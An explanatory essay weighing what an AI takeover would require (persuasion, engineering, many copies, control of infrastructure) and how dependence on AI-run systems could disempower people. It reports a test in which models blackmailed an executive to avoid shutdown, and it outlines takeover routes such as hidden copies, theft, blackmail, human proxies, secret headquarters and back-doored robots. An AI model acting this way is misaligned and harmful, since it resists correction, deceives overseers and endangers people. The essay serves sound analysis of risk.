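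In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these negotiators. Warm negotiators generally did better, while domineering ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the available value. These results could matter if AI systems have to bargain with one another, but they don't measure how well an AI system would bargain with a person, who could walk away, complain or hold a grudge.

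Anthropic published the best-known test of blackmail in 2025. The test put 16 models from several developers, one at a time, in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and models from three other companies did so in about 80 per cent.

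Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few ways other than blackmail to avoid being replaced, and companies have since released many newer models, so these rates don't predict how often a model would do this in an ordinary office today. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real (55 per cent of runs) than when it said it was in a test (7 per cent).

The test measured whether models would make a threat, not whether the threat would work. The executive was fictional, so the test couldn't show whether a real person would confess to his wife, call the police or have the computer unplugged. A real executive might also have doubted that the demands would end, since the system had just shown that it would search people's emails for secrets.

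### From one conversation to an organisation

To control an organisation, an AI system would have to influence many people repeatedly, on matters where they had something to lose. The experiments test almost none of this. Participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger, and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that they didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or persuaders whom the participants already knew and trusted.

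A modest advantage in persuading each person might become a larger one when several people must be persuaded. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with at most 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. Suppose a plan needs the approval of five sceptical managers who decide independently and are as easy to persuade as these participants. An AI system would win over all five about 2.5 per cent of the time, and a human persuader about 0.5 per cent. The AI system would be about five times as likely to succeed, but it would still nearly always fail.

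Real managers wouldn't decide alone. A manager who spotted a false claim could warn the others, and one who was convinced could help persuade them. The managers would also have to answer for the decision, unlike people giving opinions in an online survey.

An AI system might not need to persuade people with each new argument if they already relied on it. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is misleading to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. If a system gives excellent advice, it is in people's interest to trust it, and the danger is that they won't notice the one piece of advice that serves some other purpose. For example, a finance director who has followed a system's forecasts for two years with good results has little reason to check the next one.

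The eight-week experiment comes closest to testing this, because people used the chatbot for their own purposes and didn't know it had an aim. The chatbot had very little influence, but the experiment used a political question on which people already had views. People who ask for a forecast or a software repair usually have no view of their own and may be unable to check the answer. In the experiments with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied.

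## Does a takeover need superhuman persuasion, or would superhuman engineering do?

An AI system that can beat champion debaters in text is still far from controlling a government. How much more persuasive it would need to be depends on its other abilities. Writers on AI takeover disagree about the minimum ability that would be enough. Some think it is skill with people, others think it is skill with physical technology, and others think ordinary human skill would do if there were enough copies of the system.

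The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the abilities relevant to a takeover in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises them as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving one's own intelligence. Bostrom called such an ability a superpower only if it far exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of the world.

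A system that starts without much skill at social manipulation could use another strength, such as AI research, to improve its social skills. But Bostrom's takeover story includes a period of secret preparation when the system pretends to be friendly, so it has to deceive people whatever its main strength is.

### Winning people over

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, that an AI system could take over without robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by persuading millions of other people to fight for them, not through their own physical strength, and a system that could produce only words, pictures and sounds might do the same.

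Words alone probably don't explain those careers. The three men could appear before their followers in person, and their followers had seen them succeed. An AI system could use a human front man, but it would depend on him, and he might decide that he no longer needed it. Stalin also rose inside an organisation that already gave orders. As general secretary of the Communist Party, he had a great deal of influence over appointments years before he became a dictator.

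Someone who controls the top of a hierarchy doesn't have to persuade everyone below. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of Pizarro, who captured Atahualpa and then dismantled the command structures that had held millions of people together. An AI system might similarly concentrate on a few ministers, generals or company heads. But subjects can stop obeying a ruler who becomes a puppet, as the people of Tenochtitlan did with Moctezuma.

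Gaining influence needn't involve a special gift for manipulation either. When Lyndon Johnson became the Democratic leader in the US Senate in 1953, the post carried almost no formal power. Johnson arranged swaps among the 203 Senate committee seats that gave many senators seats they liked better. They then owed him favours and didn't want to miss the next swap, although many of them disliked him.

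An AI system that knew what many people wanted could arrange far more deals than Johnson could, all without deceiving anyone. Each person would be better off for accepting but might still wish the system hadn't become so powerful. One person's refusal would do little good, because everyone else would keep dealing with it. The main limit would be competition from other systems that offered similar deals and asked for less in return.

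It is hard to predict how soon AI systems might become overwhelmingly persuasive. Humans evolved while trying to persuade and see through one another, so they probably have few weaknesses that a stranger could easily exploit. But persuasion is convenient to train, because a conversation takes minutes and a developer can measure at the end whether the listener changed their mind, whereas it takes five years to learn whether a five-year plan worked. The results with debaters and canvassers fit the second argument better.

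If an AI became highly persuasive before it became very good at engineering, it would still need people to run its power stations and make its chips. Its best strategy might be to convince everyone that AI was safe, so that they would build robots faster.

In Ord's illustration of a takeover, the AI doesn't need exceptional persuasion. It hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers, takes over millions more machines, and steals money from their owners' bank accounts. It then recruits people by paying them, blackmailing them, or winning over the most susceptible with propaganda. Human criminals have done all of these things. Ord thinks the system would then be as powerful as a well-funded criminal underworld, and much harder to eliminate.

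Money and blackmail would make a misaligned AI system about as powerful as a rich criminal organisation, but no such organisation has ever taken over the world. To go further, the system would need something that human criminals lack. Ord suggests that it could run billions of cooperating copies, improve its own intelligence, develop new technology, or manipulate world leaders, so manipulation is only one of the options.

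### Building something new

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI safety research, quotes him as expecting that the first AI able to improve itself beyond human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

Yudkowsky has since described a takeover that involves very few people. The system sends designs to companies that make materials to order. It then pays or persuades one person, who doesn't know the customer is an AI system, to combine the deliveries. This produces a microscopic factory that can build better machines, after which the system no longer needs human help.

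A takeover through engineering would still need people to accept the order for parts and assemble them without becoming suspicious. Money and an ordinary cover story are often enough for that. Companies make parts every day for customers they have never met, and a technician can follow instructions for pay without believing in the project. If the design worked, the system would need very little social skill.

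The main doubt is whether the design would work. New technology usually takes a long time to develop, even when many capable people work on it. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from its first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Engineers need special materials, precise machines and repeated tests, and much of what they know comes from practice and isn't written down. Nobody has built anything like Yudkowsky's tiny factory, so the system couldn't look up how to do it.

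Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has stressed how much faster AI systems could think. According to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a million-fold speedup over the human brain is physically possible. At that speed, AI scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months.

Faster thinking shortens only part of a project, though. Suppose a project takes people five years of thinking and ten years of building and testing. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, the project still takes ten years. To finish in one year, the system would also have to build and test ten times faster, or avoid nine-tenths of that work. It could probably avoid some of it, because with centuries to think it could choose better experiments and abandon bad ideas before building them. MIRI accepts that equipment can limit the speed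 of progress, as when a discovery first requires a huge particle accelerator, and adds that the system would then be easier to monitor.

Long building times also make secrecy harder. A project that needed a new plant, hundreds of specialists and years of testing would give people many chances to ask what it was for, whereas a small order of materials might go unnoticed.

An AI system that did get the technology to remove everyone would still need electricity afterwards, and power grids would probably fail within days without people to run them. Some people think the system could manage with solar panels, salvaged chips and a few robots that could repair one another, since panels and chips can last for decades. With no rivals and no deadline, it could then rebuild industry using simple methods that are too slow for today's chip makers. Critics doubt that so few machines could survive without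 the supply chains behind them. The disagreement is partly about whether the first few robots could make repairs faster than things broke.

The need for supplies makes a sudden takeover harder than a slow one. A patient system could wait while people automated mines, factories and power stations for their own reasons, and act once it no longer needed people. It would need less engineering skill but would have to seem trustworthy for longer.

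### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that a takeover needs neither brilliant manipulation nor miraculous inventions. He considers only whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they worked together, not whether they would want to.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that around 2036 someone builds a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. By the estimates he uses, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money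 to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

This estimate is very rough, and a copy may need much more computing power if it reasons at length before it acts. But even if each copy needed ten times as much, there would still be tens of millions, more than ten times the number of people in the US armed forces.

All these copies would start on machines that people owned and could switch off. Karnofsky thinks they would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies could own it on paper, making it hard for the authorities to detect. Allies might help for money, because of threats, or in return for sincere promises of better treatment once AI systems were in charge. Copies working for a company might also break into its systems and appear to do their jobs while using its computers for their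 own plans.

Payment and ordinary deception would get misaligned AIs much of the human help they needed. People routinely rent buildings to strangers, sell them equipment and do jobs for them, and AI copies with the skills of well-paid engineers and traders might have plenty of money. Permission is harder to buy, since a large site needs a grid connection and inspections, but a company that seemed to be building an ordinary data centre could apply openly.

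Secrecy becomes harder as the number of helpers grows. Suppose each helper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting something that leads to a serious investigation. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with 100 helpers, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Helpers who think they work for a normal company are much less likely to report anything, but only while their tasks look normal. Ordinary deception can also fail against a single careful person, like the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code in July 2026.

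Karnofsky thinks that the AI copies could survive some exposure, because governments hesitate to attack small, well-armed countries and might also hesitate to attack a headquarters whose purpose was unclear. He compares the AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless local uprisings until it sees a chance to win together. The comparison assumes that AI systems in many places would recognise the same moment and trust one another to act on it, which people planning a revolution often fail to do.

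### What robots change

While capable robots are scarce, an AI system that wants physical work done has to get people to do it. Factories worldwide use more than four million industrial robots, but most of these repeat fixed movements in prepared places, and people install and repair them. Binder expected an automated economy to grow slowly at first because more capable machines are in short supply. So an AI system in 2026 that wanted its own industry would need a great many human workers, probably for years.

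Better robots would make each of these takeover stories less dependent on people. In Yudkowsky's story, a robot could replace the technician. In Karnofsky's, the AI copies could operate machines inside their headquarters and hire fewer helpers. Karnofsky also imagines people unknowingly building robots with hidden back doors that let AI systems take control of the robots later. With better robots, a system that relied on persuasion would no longer have to keep its followers willing to work, and could have less to lose by turning on them.

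Even with robots, a misaligned AI would still need secrecy or permission, at least at first. People will own most of the robots and can usually see what a warehouse full of them is making. While that is true, a system that was very good at engineering would still have to mislead the owners or make something they were happy to have.

### Does intelligence bring power?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) questions whether much greater intelligence would bring much greater power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them. He also points out that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared,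 without any spectacular gain in physical power.

Davis also objects that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI replies that saving time is what makes a fast system dangerous, because an opponent who has had centuries to prepare can do things that nobody else is ready for. That is a good answer where thinking is the bottleneck, but it helps less where the system has to wait for a factory to open or a person to answer an email.

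Davis argues that a system that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in social manipulation, so a master manipulator would need to understand what people consider right. He then asks why it should be hard to make a system follow a morality it already understands. MIRI answers that anyone can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. Con artists, for example, often know what an honest person would do. Davis has still found a useful test of a system's ability to manipulate people, since a system that couldn't understand why people felt betrayed would be bad at keeping allies.

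Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace argues that intelligence makes a much smaller difference within one society, noting that Mensa isn't a major force in the world and citing an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

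An AI system a little cleverer than a person shouldn't expect to invent better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace also notes that a person's power depends on wages, rights and positions, which people may not grant to AI systems. If the owners of an AI system keep what it earns, it has no money to pay helpers unless it steals or finds an owner willing to hold money on its behalf.

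This objection is strong against a lone genius taking over quickly, but much weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of copies can read most of what people have written and share what they learn. Grace allows that many AI systems could make great progress together, and guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. The number of copies matters partly because together they would be more like a society than an individual.

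### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to do best at tasks whose results people can check soon, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They expect a much smaller advantage in planning years ahead, because the world is hard to predict. A better computer greatly improves this week's weather forecast but hardly helps predict the weather on a particular day next year. Similarly, an elaborate plan to take over the world would depend on the reactions of many people, and most of its later steps would be based on guesses.

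Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability. They cite Swedish data on men's scores in army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2, though the company heads earned three times as much. But these scores compare people who think at roughly the same speed and can each be in only one place. The tests may also miss the social skills that companies look for in a leader.

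They are sceptical about social manipulation too, and point out that a clever person still finds it hard to persuade a dog to part with a bone or a child with a toy. People do get bones away from dogs, though, often by offering something better or shutting the dog in another room. A person can control a dog's surroundings without being very good at changing its mind, which suggests that an AI system with enough physical power could also do without brilliant persuasion.

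Barak and Edelman mainly argue that a misaligned system would face people with their own AI tools. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm made up entirely of AI systems, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have a large advantage. Karnofsky would reply that the people's AI tools might side with the misaligned system. Barak and Edelman think developers can build very useful tools that have only short-term goals and so would have no reason to want a takeover.

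They wrote this in 2022, when AI systems could handle only short pieces of work. Systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so useful tools already have to plan further ahead than they did then. A day is still very short compared with the years it takes to build up an industry or win control of a country, but a system may not need a detailed plan for all those years. Politicians often gain power by preparing in a general way and using opportunities nobody foresaw, and many copies of a system could watch for many opportunities at once.

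### Is there an efficient market for power?

In an efficient market, prices already reflect what people know, so it is very hard to find an easy profit that others have missed. Some people think power works similarly. Politicians, generals, companies and criminals all want it, so if there were an easy way to get it, somebody would probably have used it already.

People also adapt to new tricks. A hacker who finds a flaw in a program can use it on every unprotected computer that runs the program, but a society that notices a new kind of fraud starts to warn people, pass laws and question strangers more closely. If AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for influence, and each might end up with less of it. In the contest described earlier, each of four equal rivals netted much less than each of two.

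This argument is convincing about methods that many people have already tried, but weaker about methods that no person could use, such as holding a million conversations at once and remembering all of them. It also goes too far if it implies that nobody can seize a state, since Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler all did. They needed some luck and had to work within the politics of their countries, but they also deliberately sought power and were good at getting it.

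An AI system could therefore work through human proxies, supplying an ambitious person with money, speeches, information and strategy, and would not need to look like a leader itself. Unlike a human adviser, it could support many such people at once and drop the ones who failed. If fifty people each had a 1 in 50 chance of taking over a country, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64 per cent. The system could also wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did for years with little success before a war gave him an opening. A proxy who became dictator could then order people to build power stations and computer factories, providing the physical labour the system lacked.

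The proxies would be agents too, and once in office, one of them might want the system switched off or might use its help against the other forty-nine. Their chances of success wouldn't be fully independent, because the exposure of one would make people look for the rest. Controlling one country also would not give the system control of the world. An AI system that backed proxies wouldn't need charisma of its own, but it would still need to choose people well and keep power over them after they got what they wanted.

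### Comparing the requirements

A takeover probably doesn't need superhuman persuasion if the system can pay people and hide what the work is for. Superhuman engineering would be enough if it produced a technology that needed very few helpers and very little testing, but nothing built so far suggests how quickly a system could develop one. With less impressive technology, the system would need many more people and would have to keep up ordinary deception for much longer. The AI copies in Karnofsky's argument could compensate by doing a lot of ordinary work at once, if they cooperated and people kept building the machines they ran on.

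| Source of advantage | What it assumes | What would block it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People keep following the system, or a leader it supports, when the stakes are high | Rival persuaders, suspicion, proxies who turn against the system | AI systems beat expert persuaders in single conversations, but the effects mostly fade and nobody has tested lasting control |
| Engineering | New designs work with few experiments, and a few paid helpers are enough | Long building and testing times, lack of materials, a need for human upkeep | Large projects have taken years even with many experts, and in 2026 few machines can replace human workers across industry |
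| Numbers | Many copies of roughly human ability cooperate, and get money and safe computers | People switching off servers, helpers reporting them, copies failing to cooperate | Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, but the number of copies is a rough estimate |

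## Does control of infrastructure and resources give control over people?

An AI system that ran a power grid would have power over nature. Its power over the people who used the electricity would depend on how badly they needed it and whether they could get it elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A can give or withhold, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. Emerson gave no exact formula because he thought experiments would have to determine it.

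By power Emerson meant the amount of resistance that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. He treated it as a feature of a relationship and not of a person. A builder who needs a loan depends heavily on the only lender in town. If a second lender opens, the first has as much money as before but much less power. Dependence usually runs both ways, since lenders also need borrowers, so there are two equations:

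P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The difference between them is A's power advantage.

### A city with one supplier

Suppose a single AI system supplies all of a city's electricity. If the supply stopped, the city would lose $500 million a month. The supplier would lose the city's payments of $90 million a month but could sell the electricity to other cities for $60 million, leaving it $30 million worse off. On Emerson's rule, the supplier could get the city to accept almost any demand that cost the city less than $500 million a month, while the city could win concessions worth only $30 million.

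If the city keeps its old gas plants in working order, and running them would cost an extra $50 million a month, it would refuse any demand that cost more than that. The table also shows what happens if the supplier's six customer cities bargain together, so that the supplier has nobody else to sell to.

| Situation | City's loss if supply stops | Supplier's loss per city | Supplier's power advantage |
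|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 500 | 30 | 470 |
| Gas plants ready | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| No fallback, six cities together | 500 | 90 | 410 |
| Gas plants ready, six cities together | 50 | 90 | −40 |

Bargaining together helps the cities only a little if they have no fallback, because they need electricity far more than the supplier needs their money. If they also have gas plants, they have the advantage. Emerson lists bargaining together and having a fallback among four ways to correct an unequal relationship. The other two are to want the good less, for instance by using less electricity, and to make the stronger side want more of what the weaker side offers.

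The gas plants protect the city only if they can start quickly and don't depend on the supplier. They would be of little use if they took three months to restart, or if the same AI system ordered their fuel. They are also expensive to maintain, and the expense becomes harder to justify with each year that passes without a blackout. Eventually the city might sell the plants, and the engineers who knew how to run them would retire. A patient AI system could therefore gain a lot of power over the city just by being cheap and reliable.

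Emerson also noticed that people under pressure often change their values so that giving in hurts less. The city might at first resent the supplier for deciding which factories get electricity at busy times, and later come to see this as normal. That would make the demand easier to bear but leave the city just as dependent, so the supplier could make more demands. The supplier would still have to turn that dependence into obedience, usually by a threat, and the city would have to believe both the threat and the promise to keep supplying electricity if it obeyed.

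### Whose power over nature?

In his 1943 lectures *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is always "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". He gave the example of air travel. Anyone who can afford a ticket may fly, but the people who make, own or sell aeroplanes can refuse to let them. Lewis didn't think public ownership would change this, because a government could then withhold things from its people. He added that each generation has power over later ones, which have to live in the world it leaves them.

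Emerson's rule implies that power over nature becomes power over people when its owner can withhold something that they need and can't easily get elsewhere. Lewis's claim that it always does is too strong, since a farmer who has learned to rotate crops doesn't need anyone's permission to go on doing it. Lewis's worry therefore applies more to an AI service that runs on its owner's computers than to a model that people can download and run themselves.

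According to Harrington's book review, *Heinrich Popitz, ‘Phenomena of Power’*, Popitz, the sociologist whom Bales quotes on planting trees and poisoning forests, distinguished four kinds of power: the power in a single act, the power to punish or reward, the authority that people inwardly accept, and the power of facts on the ground, such as settling land or controlling resources. The last kind can shape people's lives without any orders. If the AI supplier builds a new power line to the city's northern suburbs and none to the southern ones, factories will tend to move north and families will follow the jobs.

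Popitz also imagined a prison camp in which a few inmates build a stove. The others come to depend on it for their food, and in return for using it they fetch supplies, cook, hand out meals and sabotage anyone who tries to build a second stove. In Emerson's terms, the owners keep their power by destroying the alternatives. The others could overthrow the owners together, but each needs to eat in the meantime. Because the case is imaginary, it illustrates how a small advantage can grow but not how often this happens.

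### Payment networks

The global payment system is a real case of control over infrastructure becoming power over people. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages that banks use to arrange payments. Farrell and Newman (2019) recount in *Weaponised interdependence* that it sent its first message in 1977 and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted an efficient way to send messages and did not plan to dominate the market. Each bank that joined gave others more reason to join and less reason to leave.

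A government that controls a network's central hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury used legal orders to get SWIFT's records and trace terrorist money. In 2012 the European Union and the United States forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, including the central bank. Iran made ending this ban a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme, and the eventual agreement lifted it.

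Iran badly needed the network and had no good alternative, so Emerson's rule implies that it was under heavy pressure. Dahl's measure depends on how much the ban changed what Iran did. That is harder to determine, because Iran also faced an oil embargo at the time and nobody knows what it would have conceded without the ban.

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and threatened to have Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT again. The European Union objected, but SWIFT disconnected major Iranian banks later that year. Using a chokepoint gives others a reason to build a way around it, and Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, had already suggested that Europe might need its own payment channels.

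Governments, not SWIFT, decided to put pressure on Iran. SWIFT had resisted requests for its records through most of the 1990s, and it gave way when governments with legal authority over it insisted. Farrell and Newman argue that only states with physical or legal jurisdiction over a hub can use it this way, and only if their own laws and institutions allow it. An AI company that ran such a hub would be in much the same position as SWIFT, as long as governments could still force it to comply.

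### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic showed how a customer and a supplier can each fear the other's power. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of its Claude models and defence contractors' use of them in Pentagon work.

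The Pentagon feared depending on software that its maker could change or limit. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. According to Press Rundown, the majority found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national-security risk.

In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In August, a judge in San Francisco had ruled a parallel designation under a different law unlawful. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full appeals court to take up the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three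 major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because several other American companies make advanced models. If Anthropic had been the only one, the military would have had to do without them. The Pentagon's power over Anthropic also extended beyond their contract, because the designation affected what other companies could buy.

Anthropic stated its conditions openly, so the Pentagon could reject them and contest them in court. A misaligned AI system inside military software would have no reason to announce which orders it would refuse. The Pentagon might discover that it depended on the system only when the system failed to carry out an order.

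### What holds owners back

Owning a power station gives a company control of it only while other people respect or enforce its ownership. A government that dislikes what the company is doing can fine it, put government managers in charge or seize the plant. Taking a power station from an AI system would be even easier at present, because the law doesn't let an AI system own anything.

Seizing infrastructure is easier than running it, though. Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, but the British technicians left, the big oil companies organised a boycott, and exports almost stopped. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, most of the foreign pilots left too, but Egypt found enough replacements to keep ships moving. A city that seized its AI-run grid would similarly need engineers who could operate it to keep the power on.

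Suppliers also need their customers. The European Union got about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. Russia cut most of its pipeline deliveries in 2022, which raised prices sharply. But European countries bought gas elsewhere and used less, and by 2023 Russia's share was about 15 per cent. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, made its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Russia had overestimated how long Europe would depend on its gas.

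The people who operate infrastructure can also refuse to work for whoever controls it. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared a new German government under Wolfgang Kapp. Kapp held the government buildings, but workers responded with a general strike that cut off the city's water, gas and electricity, and he gave up within days.

### When the limits fail

Each of these limits depends on people doing something that an AI system might one day do instead. A strike works because nobody else can run the waterworks. A government can seize a power station because its police will go there and its engineers can run it. Customers have power over a supplier that needs their money to pay for fuel, repairs and staff, but a system with its own mines, factories and robots would need very little from them. In the table above, the supplier's loss would fall from 30 towards zero, and the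 cities would gain almost nothing by bargaining together.

Soldiers and police matter most, because they decide who wins when other means of control fail. The philosopher David Hume reasoned that the few who govern must rely on opinion, because the governed outnumber them and so always have force on their side. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. An army of machines might have no one in it who could refuse orders. If a misaligned AI system controlled those machines, or the software that directed them, Hume's reasoning would no longer hold, and a government could not enforce its laws against the system.

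The order of these changes would make a big difference. If AI systems ran the factories but people still staffed the police and army, a government could take back the factories, although it might not be able to run them. If AI systems ran the army first, they would be like the coup leaders of 1920, who had force but still depended on human workers. People would be in the weakest position once AI had replaced the workers as well as the police and army.

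### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition could cause people to lose these sources of influence, even if no AI system tries to take them away. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. We rarely notice the second reason because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

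The process would start in the economy. A company that lets AI systems do the work and make the decisions can undercut one that insists on human staff, because AI systems don't need rest, can copy themselves to meet demand, and are subject to fewer taxes and rules than human workers. People who expect this have less reason to train for jobs that may disappear, which makes them easier to replace.

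Wages pay for much of what people buy, and what people buy shapes what companies make. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the US economy, and that about 60 per cent of the country's output has gone to workers for over a century. If workers' share fell towards zero, people would have less to spend unless they owned enough capital or received enough from the state. Companies would then have less reason to make what people wanted.

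Similarly, a state that collected most of its taxes from AI profits would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens than one that taxed their wages. AI could also give governments far more influence over what people read and believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. AI could increasingly replace people as artists and even as companions, leaving human tastes with less influence over which cultural works and ideas spread.

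People might try to use one of these systems to protect their place in another, for instance by voting to tax automated companies. But those companies would be growing richer and could spend money to change the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these links between the systems make the process hard to stop, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

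People might also not notice how much control they were losing. Suppose people's spending directs 90 units of a country's economic activity and grows by 3 per cent a year, while AI systems direct the other 10 units, which grow by 20 per cent a year. After thirty years, people would be spending about 2.4 times as much but directing only about 8 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI systems also outbid people for land and energy, so that many people could no longer afford basic necessities.

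In Emerson's terms, institutions would stop depending on people, but people would still depend on institutions. This could happen without any misaligned AI system, so it is a different danger from the one in Carlsmith's argument. It would make that danger worse, though, because people would have fewer ways to stop a misaligned system that tried to take over.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. It builds on the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often treat their citizens badly because their rulers can live on the income from those resources. A government that depends on taxing workers has a selfish reason to build schools and roads. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have the same effect as oil on a much larger scale, leaving companies and governments with little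 reason to invest in people.

Drago and Laine describe companies as pyramids that AI would replace from the bottom up, starting with junior staff, which would also close the usual route to senior jobs. They focus on the incentives of the people at the top, who might keep their own power for some time, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe systems that drift away from human control. Drago and Laine's remedies include spreading AI tools widely, so that ordinary people stay economically useful, and strengthening democratic institutions before the change comes.

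The comparison with oil is open to dispute. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed many countries over long periods and found that a growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. But even the countries richest in oil needed people as workers, officials and soldiers, so their history is weak evidence about a country that needed hardly anyone.

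Pensioners are perhaps a better objection to both arguments. Most no longer work, yet in many rich democracies they receive a large part of public spending, partly because they vote in large numbers. So people can keep political power after the economy stops needing their labour. But in these societies, most of those who collect taxes, count votes and enforce court orders are humans who expect to grow old themselves. It is less clear whether people would keep this power if everyone were in the pensioners' position.

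Ryan Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can cheaply make AI systems do what their users want. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them, invest for them and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a faithful assistant can't change its owner's incentives. An assistant might correctly advise a manager that the company will fail unless it replaces its staff with AI, and every rival's assistant would give the same advice. This answer is strongest where people can't make binding agreements. If AI assistants made such agreements much easier, for example by monitoring compliance, companies might agree to limits that none of them would accept alone.

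*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in these scenarios, including the one Kulveit and colleagues propose, because they assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Building AI takes chips, electricity, investment and political permission, and people who were losing their incomes might disrupt all of these. Falling wages could also leave companies with fewer customers, and so with less money to spend on AI. Whether people would react strongly enough probably depends on the speed of the change. If workers' share of national income fell from 60 to 30 per cent in three years, strikes and new laws would probably follow almost at once. At one percentage point a year, the same fall would take thirty years, and by then a strike might no longer stop much.

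## Are rival AI systems a bigger obstacle than humans?

A strike or a new law might come too late to stop a misaligned AI system. Another AI system might act sooner, because it could think as fast, copy itself as easily and know the same engineering. In the Tullock contest, an agent's net payoff was far lower against an equal rival than against one whose effort cost nine times as much per unit. If people are like the weaker rival, other AI systems would be a bigger obstacle to an advanced AI system than people would.

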